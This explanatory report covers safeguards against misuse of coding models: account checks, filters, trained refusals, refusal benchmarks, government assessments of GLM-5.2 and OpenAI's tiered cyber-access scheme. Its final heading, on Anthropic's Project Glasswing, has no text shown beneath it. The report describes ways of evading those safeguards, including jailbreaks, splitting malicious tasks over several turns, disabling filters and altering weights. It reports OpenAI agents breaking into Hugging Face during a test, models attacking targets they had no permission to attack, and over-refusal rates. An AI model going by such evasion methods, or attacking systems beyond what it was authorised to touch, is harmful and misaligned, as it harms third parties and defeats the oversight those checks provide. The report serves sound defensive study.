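# Access controls and output filters against misuse of open-weight and fine-tuned coding models

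## Open-weight coding models and the places a safeguard can sit

A coding model is a language model specialised for writing, editing and testing software. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish its trained parameters, which lets anyone download and run it. These are open-weight models, and companies adopt them for lower cost, data privacy and greater control, according to Maor (2026) in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*.

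A model that can find and repair a security flaw can usually also help someone exploit it. Developers try to limit this by checking who uses a model, filtering its inputs and outputs, and training it to decline some requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training, filters and the enforcement of usage policies all fail to give reliable assurance once the weights are public. That is hard to dispute when the misuser is a determined expert, but not everyone who might misuse a coding model is an expert, and not every open-weight model runs on its user's own machine. It is therefore more useful to ask which safeguards stop which misusers in which settings.

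### From weights to a coding agent

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Anyone who has a copy of the trained weights has the model. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion of these numbers, or parameters, of which about 32 billion are active at any one time.

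*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the network on an enormous body of data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) or on scores that reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). Refusals come largely from post-training. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, takes much less computing power than pre-training, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. The result is a derivative model, and the model it started from is its base model. Some researchers use "base model" only for the raw product of pre-training, but companies also use it for any existing model they build on.

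Composer 2, a coding model from the code-editor company Cursor, is a full-scale example of this process. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued pre-training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a mix of data dominated by code, then applied reinforcement learning on software tasks in environments built to resemble real Cursor sessions. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct and concise code, along with style, communication and sensible use of tools. On Cursor's own benchmark, the score rose from 36.0 for the base model to 61.3. The later Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi weights, but Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, and SpaceX has since acquired Cursor.

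Early code models completed the line a programmer was typing. Later, chat assistants answered requests with text. If a chatbot writes a program, a person still has to copy it, run it and return with any error message. A coding agent handles those steps itself. It receives a task and a working environment, then takes a series of actions, using the result of each to choose the next. Composer 2, for example, has tools to read and edit files, run commands, and search a codebase or the web. The end product is usually a set of changed files rather than a message.

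This matters for misuse because a user who cannot debug a malicious program may no longer need to. The harm can also lie in an action that does not appear in the opening request, such as running a command against someone else's server.

Agents also have a safeguard that chatbots did not need, a sandbox that limits what the agent can access. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex agent runs in an isolated container with network access off by default, though users can allow access to specific sites or to the whole internet. The sandbox protects against accidents and outsiders who hijack the agent, but it does little to stop a user who intends harm.

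### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to check whether a web server has a certain flaw and to write code proving that an attacker could exploit it. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, routinely make such requests, but an intruder might use the same words. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model released that February, gives enough detail to follow the request from start to finish.

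1. Account check (system-level). The service establishes who is asking. OpenAI requires a login for the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities, and users who often draw on the riskier dual-use functions must verify their identity to keep them.
2. Input screening (system-level). A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which sorts it into categories running from low-risk dual-use work to harmful action.
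3. Answer or refusal (model-level). The request reaches the weights. OpenAI trained this model to help fully with low-risk dual-use requests, to give a limited answer to high-risk ones, and to refuse unauthorised destructive actions against other people's systems.
4. Output screening (system-level). The same pair of classifiers checks the model's tool calls and its replies. OpenAI can block a reply, or route risky traffic to a less capable model.
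5. Logging and later review (system-level). Flags add up against the account. Automated analysis follows, with human reviewers for some high-risk cases, and the user may get a warning, lose some capabilities, or lose the account.

Only step 3 takes place in the weights. Safeguards of that kind, which Bengio and colleagues describe as "baked into the model parameters", go wherever the weights go. The other four steps depend on the provider's software and staff, so a downloaded copy comes without them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) makes a similar distinction for an earlier coding model, between "model-level" mitigations such as safety training and "product-level" ones.

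*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows that system-level safeguards are separate from trained refusals. To measure the full capabilities of competing American models, CAISI ran them with their system-level safeguards disabled and their trained refusals still active. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had no system-level safeguards to disable, because CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it controlled with no added filter, as a self-hosting user would.

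CAISI's results also show a weakness in relying on step 3 alone. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but it refused none of ten agentic exploit-development tasks that lacked openly malicious framing. A trained refusal depends on the text of the conversation, and the text of a dual-use request seldom shows what the code is for. A provider can also use the account's history and, sometimes, a verified name.

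Some providers now feed that extra knowledge back into the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of safeguards for the company's newer flagship: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of abuse. It adds that accounts OpenAI assesses as higher risk receive a broader range of refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model says the company trained it to shift its refusal boundary for flagged users. This behaviour is in the weights, but the server sends the flag that triggers it. The safeguard would therefore lose most of its value in a downloaded model, where the user decides whether to set the flag.

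### The same request in four settings

When a developer offers a closed model through its own API (the interface through which other programs send requests), all five steps apply and the developer runs them all. It can tighten a filter for every customer overnight. The filters also affect people with no harmful purpose. When Cursor ran OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's filters refused five tasks for one model and three for another, and Cursor scored them as failures. Many requests also arrive through another company's product, so thousands of people may share one customer account. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier for each end user, so it can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

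In the second setting, the original developer or an unrelated business with suitable hardware hosts an open-weight model and sells access. Requests still pass through the host's servers, so every step remains possible, but the host decides which ones to include. CAISI warns that tests of hosted versions of the same weights may give different results from its own, especially on safeguards. A user who dislikes one host's filter can also look for another host with the same model. This is harder with a closed model, because its developer decides which other companies, if any, may offer it.

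A coding product built on another company's weights divides the responsibility further. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, including whatever refusals it has, and Cursor changed the weights to make Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that the commercial licence ran through a third firm, Fireworks, which runs models for other companies. Cursor did not disclose the base model at launch, and outsiders had no way of knowing whose safety training Composer 2 had started from until Kimi employees examined the product and the connection became public. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many hands, sometimes in several countries, which makes it harder to say who is accountable for a harm. The original developer need never see users' requests, so screening them is up to the product company and its host.

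With self-hosting, there is no provider. The model's refusals come with the weights, but the operator has to install any other safeguards, and some do. An NVIDIA tutorial, for example, shows how to run StarCoder2-7B, a small coding model, on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, behind a guardrail that refuses requests for files a company has reserved for human programmers. This guardrail works to protect the operator's codebase, but it doesn't protect anyone the operator might attack. A user with access to the model can trivially disable an external filter, as Casper and colleagues point out, and with more effort can alter the weights, which is known as tampering.

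Many people self-host models for good reasons, one of which is to avoid safeguards on hosted models that interfere with legitimate work. *How America Talked Itself Into Chinese*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes researchers frustrated by classifiers that downgrade their legitimate work. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco Talos, reports that after the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the company's usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic investigation, and its staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2.

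A developer that releases a model's weights also cannot reverse that decision. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that a developer hosting its own model can, after release, monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, since that is an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

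*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) classifies safeguards by how much control each requires over the environment where the model runs. The table applies this classification to the four settings.

| Safeguard | Closed model behind its developer's API | Open-weight model hosted by a company | Product built on another company's weights | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Developer controls it and alone can drop it | Host controls it and can drop it | Product company controls it and can drop it | None, unless the operator adds one; operator can drop it |
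| Input and output screening | Developer controls it and alone can switch it off | Host chooses whether to have any and can switch it off | Product company or its host chooses; whichever runs it can switch it off | None, unless the operator adds it; operator can switch it off |
| Trained refusals | Developer trains them; customers can shift them only if it offers fine-tuning | Original developer trained them; host can change the weights | Original developer trained them; product company can change them, on purpose or by accident | Original developer trained them; operator can change the weights |
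| Logging and account review | Developer controls both and can stop them | Host controls both and can stop them | Product company and its host control their own records and can stop keeping them | Operator controls any logs; no outside reviewer |
| Update or withdrawal | Developer, for all users | Host, for its own service only | Product company, for its own product only | Operator only; nobody can recall the copy |

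### Three kinds of misuser

OpenAI's system card separates two kinds of cyber misuse. One is episodic and opportunistic: phishing, password theft, basic malware and simple ransomware. The other is a sustained campaign, with custom tools and coordination over time, for purposes such as espionage or large-scale disruption. Opportunists vary a good deal in skill, so it helps to split them into two groups, making three rough types in all.

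The curious novice has little or no programming ability and needs nearly everything from the model: working code, instructions for using it, and repairs when it fails. A partial answer is of little use, and a refusal may end the attempt. Some evidence that skill matters comes from OpenAI, which had outside testers attack its classifiers. The more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a safeguard across a whole set of test requests), while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. OpenAI calls this anecdotal, and even the weaker groups were recruited testers, so a novice would probably do worse. Hardware is another obstacle, though only for large models. GLM-5.2 has roughly 744 billion parameters, and in the compressed form that CAISI ran, at one byte each, the weights alone fill about 744 gigabytes, some thirty times the memory of the card in NVIDIA's tutorial.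 A novice can run a small model at home but will probably use a strong one through somebody else's service, where an account check and a filter can still apply.

A criminal with some skill can already write and run code, but wants to do it faster and more often. They need components more than a finished attack, and a component can look like ordinary software. They can tell good output from bad and fix the errors. A refusal delays them by a few minutes. Losing an account is a bigger setback, particularly if the next one requires identification, but they can compare services and rent hardware when a strong model is worth the price.

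Organised and state groups are not limited by access to basic malware. OpenAI reviewed past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid detection. A model is valuable to these groups if it supplies those skills at a scale their own staff cannot, so they want the most capable model they can get. They also have the money to host one and the expertise to retrain it. Cisco Talos, a security vendor, writes that state-sponsored actors moved their research to self-hosted models after being banned from the leading companies' APIs, though this is an observation rather than a count. The move would have lost them little capability, since CAISI judged the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar to those of Opus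 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released that February.

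## What counts as harmful code and how resistance to misuse is measured

Writers on code security often conflate three kinds of code. Malicious code is software designed to do harm, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Insecure code is ordinary software with an accidental flaw, such as a login form that lets an intruder read the customer database. Dual-use security code, which includes most of what penetration testers write, can be used for both defence and attack.

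Tests for malicious code check whether a model declines harmful requests, while tests for insecure code look for bugs in its answers to harmless ones. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious-code prompts and found that many self-described "code security" benchmarks only test for bugs. A model could get full marks on one of those benchmarks and still write ransomware on request. Access controls, filters and refusals deal with malicious and dual-use code, while insecure code is a quality problem.

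The definitions are easy to apply to ransomware but harder to apply to the tools security professionals use. A proof of concept, for example, is a short program that shows a known flaw is real. The software's maker needs it to reproduce the bug, and customers need it to check that the fix worked, but an intruder can use it to attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix. It is therefore dual-use, and how dangerous it is depends on what it does (crashing a program is much less serious than taking over the machine) and how many people are still exposed.

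A technician's remote administration tool and a spy's remote access trojan both let their user control a computer from elsewhere, and they may share nearly all their functions. They differ in whether the computer's owner has agreed. Sometimes the design gives a clue, since a help desk has little reason to hide its software from the person it is helping. A password auditor gives no such clue. Organisations use it to guess their own stored passwords so that staff with weak ones can change them, but a thief can run exactly the same program on a stolen copy of the password file.

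### How researchers build a refusal test

Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) built *RMCBench*, the first benchmark dedicated to testing whether models refuse to produce malicious code. They searched GitHub for popular malware repositories and had ChatGPT summarise what the programs did. From the summaries they wrote plain-English requests, some naming the malicious purpose and others describing only the program's function. They combined some of the requests that described only function with public jailbreaks. In the remaining prompts, the model receives malicious code and has to fill in a missing part or translate it into another programming language.

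| RMCBench task | Prompts | Average refusal rate across 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Request that names the malicious purpose | 80 | 60.8% |
| Request that describes only the function | 102 | 28.4% |
| Functional request with a public jailbreak | 100 | 36.2% |
| Completing malicious code | 100 | 15.4% |
| Translating malicious code | 91 | 7.3% |

The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the absolute figures are outdated, but the pattern is still relevant. Refusals more than halved when prompts omitted the telltale words. Jailbreaks did not reliably help the attacker. Many of the templates targeted ChatGPT, and six of the eleven models refused more often with a jailbreak than without one.

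RMCBench classifies code as malicious largely by its source. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the answers and told it to treat the code in every completion and translation prompt as malicious. Any completion counted as a failure, even if the added lines were harmless on their own. The popular malware repositories it draws on probably include much teaching and research material, so some of those failures may be answers that would be useful for teaching security.

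*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents MalwareBench, a benchmark of 320 manually written requests covering 29 kinds of malicious function. Applying 11 published jailbreak methods to these requests produces 3,520 prompts. Across 29 models, the average refusal rate was 60.93% for the plain requests. With jailbreaks, it fell to 39.92% according to the paper's abstract, or 49.65% according to its main results table. Li and colleagues also scored the quality of answers that were not refusals, from 1 for an irrelevant answer to 4 for a full explanation with well-developed code.

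### Four measures and their blind spots

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, and refusal rate is the share it declines. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can also attempt a request and fail. Models with similar refusal rates are therefore not always equally safe. CodeGen, with 350 million parameters, refused 54.57% of MalwareBench's jailbroken prompts and mostly produced nonsense for the rest. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with 236 billion, refused 53.64% but gave much better answers to the rest. With each refusal counted as zero, the average quality score was 0.57 for CodeGen and 1.54 for DeepSeek, or roughly 1.3 and 3.3 out of 4 for the answers they did give.

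Attack success rates also depend on what counts as fulfilling a request. Young and Moody's review describes JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test of coding agents. Agents starting from an empty workspace accepted 61% of the malicious requests on average, while 27% of attacks ran from end to end. Either figure could be reported as the success rate. The agents' tools also affect the rate, since putting a model inside an agent raised attack success by a factor of about 1.6 compared with prompting the model directly.

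The measured refusal rate also depends on the grader, which is usually another language model. Li and colleagues had three models grade the same answers, and the average refusal rate was 45% with GPT-4o as the grader, 63% with GPT-4o-mini, and 41% with Llama 3.3. They also had three experts label 300 answers. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 90% of the time on whether an answer was a refusal, but matched them on both refusal and exact quality score only 68% of the time. A ten-point difference between two models tested in different papers may therefore mean very little.

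Neither measure captures the harm to legitimate users. A model that declines every request has a perfect attack success rate of zero. Measuring over-refusal, the share of legitimate requests that a model declines, reveals this problem, but it requires harmless test requests that resemble harmful ones. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 introduced such a measure for security questions in 2024. Even a low over-refusal rate can affect many people, since most users who ask for security help are defenders, according to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the data and testing company Scale AI. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 security requests are malicious, and that a model refuses 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It would refuse 95 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones, so about five in six of the refused requests would be legitimate.

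The fourth measure is retained coding ability. To check whether safety training has damaged a model's general skill, researchers give it ordinary programming exercises before and after the training and compare the share it solves on the first attempt. Because these exercises don't involve security, they can't show whether the model has started refusing requests from penetration testers.

Some newer tests combine several measures. Oathout and colleagues score the user's request separately from the model's answer, and count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They report that the leading open-weight model gave violating answers to 44% of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, compared with less than 16% for any closed frontier model and less than 1% for the best two. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that balances refusing harmful requests against answering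 harmless ones, and tests whether refusals withstand common adversarial techniques. A single index is convenient for buyers, but it has to set how much a harmful answer counts relative to a needless refusal, and a malware laboratory would want a different weighting from a school.

### Malicious requests spread over several turns

A user can also divide a malicious task into steps that each look harmless. Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around this problem in *MoCHA*. They used language models to generate prompts in 13 malware categories: 1,821 direct requests, 5,430 jailbroken versions and 3,601 multi-turn prompts that split a task into as many as five parts. They tested on two sets of 200 prompts, one covering all the threat categories and the other containing only logic bombs, malicious code that lies dormant until some condition is met. The training data has no examples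 of logic bombs.

Averaged over the two sets, closed models rejected between 13.0% and 54.5% of the prompts, and open-weight models between 2.5% and 49.0%. Amazon's Nova Pro was among the strongest closed models, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-14B among the strongest open-weight ones. Spreading the request over several turns sharply lowered rejection rates, by 54.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 45.0 for GPT-4o compared with single-turn prompts.

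Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned nine open-weight models on about 10,000 of their prompts, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. Rejection rates rose by 17 to 31 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's rate rose from 49.0% to 79.8%, while its average score on two sets of programming exercises fell only from 80.1 to 79.3. Its rejection rate on the logic bombs alone rose from 38% to 71%, so it had learned something more general than a list of forbidden programs. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt, without any training, raised the same model's overall rejection rate only to 56.3%.

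These are good results for training that takes so few resources, though anyone who holds the weights can also train the model to comply with harmful requests. The larger gap is that Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the retrained models refuse legitimate security work, because their utility scores come from general programming exercises. That rate matters because the early steps of a divided task are harmless, and they want a model to step in only once the malicious purpose becomes evident.

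MoCHA also shows how much a refusal rate depends on the choice of prompts. The smallest Qwen coding model, with half a billion parameters, refused all 36 coding prompts from AdvBench, a widely used 2023 collection, but only 8.3% of the prompts in MoCHA.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

In CAISI's July 2026 assessment, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but no exploit-development tasks. These results come from two separate tests. The first consists of 30 single requests covering attack planning, exploit and payload development, sabotage and evading defences. Because so much cyber work is dual-use, CAISI stated the malicious purpose outright in each request. It tried every request without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against the model being tested. Grader models decided whether each answer fully complied, and a separate score measured how much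 relevant detail it contained.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with a jailbreak. When the best jailbreak did get past a refusal, it tended to make the answer less detailed.

The second test uses ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on real flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then works as an agent to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed, out of a maximum of 300, before it refused or a safeguard blocked it, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

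The tests differ in several ways. Each of the 30 requests has an explicitly malicious purpose and fits in a single message, while an ExploitBench task has no openly malicious framing and involves many small technical steps, much like a browser security engineer's work. CAISI attributes the different results to framing, saying that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive work unless the request is overtly malicious. That fits the drop in RMCBench when the malicious words are removed, but CAISI did not test the explanation directly by running the same task under both framings. Ten tasks is also a small sample. If the tasks were independent, a model with a 25% chance of refusing each one would still refuse none of the ten about one time in eighteen.

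Other tests make chance an unlikely explanation. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI assessed a newer Moonshot model. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks on a simulated company network. UK AISI separately reports that safeguards largely failed to impede its evaluations of recent open-weight models.

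For comparison, CAISI ran the safeguard tests on GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus as released to the public, with system-level safeguards on, including any specialised classifiers. GLM-5.2 had only its trained refusals. The comparison therefore shows what users of each model would encounter, but it can't separate the effect of the American models' training from that of their filters. On a parallel set of sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered much more often than the American models did.

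According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark. Opus's refusals could be seen as successful resistance to misuse or as over-refusal of legitimate work such as penetration testing, and the score alone can't settle which view is right.

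CAISI calls its safeguard figures a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompting. It did not test models with weights altered to remove refusals, so the reassuring result on the 30 malicious requests applies only to users who leave the weights unchanged.

### How far labellers agree

Every refusal rate depends on which prompts someone chose for the test. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen prompt collections and reported that none gave a standard measure of agreement among several labellers on its refusal labels. They tried to supply better labels, first in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) and then in a larger release, *Code as a Weapon* (2026).

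The larger release draws 6,675 prompts from eight earlier collections, RMCBench and MalwareBench among them. Five language models from different companies labelled every prompt, with the majority deciding. All five agreed on 76.9% of the prompts, at least four agreed on 95.0%, and only four prompts ended without a majority. Young and Moody also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

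κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed rate at which pairs of judges agreed, 0.904. P_e is the rate expected by chance. The judges gave one of the two labels to about 70% of the prompts, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 0.59. Kappa is therefore 0.767, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". The first release, with 3,133 prompts from four collections, reached 0.876.

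The judges sorted prompts into requests for runnable code and requests for knowledge, such as an explanation of how a keylogger (a program that records keystrokes) works. They did not decide whether a prompt was malicious. Young and Moody separate the two kinds of request because working malware is ready to use, while an explanation still needs a person with the skill to apply it. Models may also treat them differently. In unpublished work by the same researchers, thirteen coding models refused nearly all harmful knowledge requests, but their refusal rates for code requests were 4.5 to 71.8 points lower.

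High agreement on whether a prompt requests code is therefore little evidence of the user's intent. One prompt in the bank, for example, asks for a method of disguising what an application does. The judges split three to two over whether this was a request for code. Software companies disguise their programs to deter copying, and criminals do it to avoid detection, but nobody asked the judges which purpose the user had.

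The bank has a more serious problem as a test of refusals. About a fifth of its 4,748 code prompts come from Scam2Prompt, a collection of innocuous-looking developer requests that lead models to put links to scam sites in their code. Someone who sends one of these requests may mean no harm, and the right response is code without the scam links. A benchmark that counted refusals of these prompts as successes would reward over-refusal.

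Young and Moody's main evidence that their distinction is sound is that a second panel of judges gave the same label as the first to 94.45% of the shared prompts. They say the panels had no judge in common, but their own lists put Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next on both, so they replaced only four of the five judges. The agreement is still decent evidence of consistency among language models, but they have no human labels to compare with the models' labels.

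### Whether anyone can read intent from code

The strongest argument that code can be judged harmful without knowing the programmer's intent comes from finished programs. Software that encrypts a stranger's files, destroys the backups and displays a payment demand has no plausible innocent use outside a laboratory. Antivirus companies classify programs by what they contain and do, and RedCode, one of the thirteen collections, uses a malware-scanning service to score the code that agents write. MalwareBench also offers some support. Models refused 66.70% of its detailed requests but only 47.49% of its vague ones, as one would expect if specific functions reveal a program's purpose.

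The best argument that code alone can't show whether it is harmful is that harm can depend on permission, which leaves no trace in the program. The password auditor is the same file whether or not its user has permission to run it. An ExploitBench exploit would be the same whether a Chrome engineer or an attacker had requested it. In Scam2Prompt, the harm lies in a web address, which the researchers had to identify using databases of known scam sites. Models of the time refused only 7.3% of RMCBench's requests to translate complete malicious programs, but this doesn't show that the code lacked signs of harm, since a human analyst might have recognised it as malicious at once.

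Complete malware, which is what a novice needs, is the easiest kind of harmful code to recognize from text alone, so a refusal or filter that looks only at text has a fair chance of stopping a novice. Text provides much less evidence of harm for most dual-use work and for the components that a skilled criminal wants, because the harm depends on who is asking and whose system they mean to use the code on.

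## Control over who may use a hosted model

When the text of a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a provider can look at which account sent it. Because access control relies on the account, it works only where requests pass through a server that the provider controls.

### The parts of an access control

Registration ties requests to an account. Someone who uses a model through an API receives a key, a long secret string that their software sends with every request. The provider can link the key to whatever email address and payment details the user registered with, but it cannot see who is sending the requests, and anyone who copies the key can use it.

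Identity verification connects an account to a real person or company. The provider can then sort customers into tiers and offer different models or looser filters to those it trusts more. A rate limit caps how much an account can send in a given period. This slows an operation that needs thousands of requests, but hardly affects someone who wants one working program.

A provider that logs each account's prompts and answers can look for patterns over days or weeks before deciding whether to suspend the account.

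Some business customers are exempt from logging. Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers after it has processed a request. Its classifiers still check each exchange separately, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious misuse is visible only across several exchanges, or across accounts working together. Many organisations want the exemption because they have promised to protect other people's data, but it would also benefit an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking parts.

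OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches to this problem in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced it would keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule but considered it essential for catching attacks spread over many requests. It later relaxed the rule for companies with zero-retention agreements, which will be able to keep the data on their own servers or with particular cloud providers.

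OpenAI kept the exemption and added a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's data stays on servers the customer controls or, in a version OpenAI was still developing, on OpenAI's servers under an encryption key that only the customer holds. Automated systems search related exchanges for signs of misuse. If they find any, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity. Its staff cannot read the exchange, but they can suspend the customer. This makes dual-use work harder for OpenAI to assess, because an authorised penetration test and a break-in may produce the same alert, and OpenAI sees the details only if the customer shares them.

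### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals could verify their identity on a web page and companies could apply through their OpenAI representative. Verified users faced fewer automated blocks on dual-use work. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme. OpenAI still prohibited data theft, malware creation and unauthorised testing at every level of access, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

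In April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer security tasks. The model could also reverse-engineer compiled software, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Malware analysts need this because they seldom have the source code of the programs they study. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the wider scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but it gave the new model only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also gave the model to CAISI and UK AISI for testing.

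OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how the models respond to similar requests at three levels of access. A user asks for a proof of concept for a published flaw in React, a popular library for building web pages. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers a tool for detecting vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declines when the user asks to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program for attacking live targets and uses it to break into the vulnerable test server. The published exchange doesn't establish that the user owns the live address, so at the highest level that assurance has to come from vetting.

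OpenAI described this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not significantly more capable. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), a June update also made it more capable.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced high refusal rates on the leading models. That month OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's main model, without the system-level filters for cyber requests. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had also trained to refuse less.

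OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model's trained refusals stopped nearly everything the filters would have caught. Removing those refusals took further training. The test covers only advanced requests, so it is a poor measure of what Blue adds for code review or malware analysis, the work OpenAI recommends it for.

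Vetted customers in August mostly got a model that would comply with their requests, as the gain in skill was less consistent. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on the ExploitGym benchmark. Sol did better on ExploitBench within the usual limit of 300 turns, and on a test of finding flaws and writing them up.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, as Critical for cybersecurity, the top level on its internal scale of dangerous capabilities. It had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber only High. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software underlying many servers, and that 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown. The first customers were a small group within Daybreak Red. They faced extra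 identity and account-security requirements and more monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026).

OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test that surrounds a difficult assignment with easily compromised services that the model has no permission to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked them in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The training should help prevent a repeat of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. It gives much less protection against a dishonest customer, who can tell the model that the victim's server is an authorised target.

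By late November the rules published by OpenAI were as follows.

| Access | Who qualifies | What OpenAI checks | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary account holders | Account and plan | Nothing; standard safeguards apply to every model |
| Daybreak Blue, individual | Approved adults | Identity, intended use and other signs of trust; a hardware security key protects the login | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, for work such as malware analysis and checking patches |
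| Daybreak Blue, organisation | Approved organisations; a company's administrator must submit the application | The organisation, its security work and the workspace it will use | The same, for staff or projects that the organisation selects |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with rare exceptions for individuals | Separate approval for advanced security work | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
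| GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers with a further approval | Required security setup, including a list of approved network addresses; zero-retention customers also need Private Safety Processing | Access to GPT-6 Cyber |

Even after approval, an organisation's administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and the user has to turn it on for each request. A company can therefore give its security team a model with looser safeguards without giving it to the whole workforce. Paying more does not guarantee approval.

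### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

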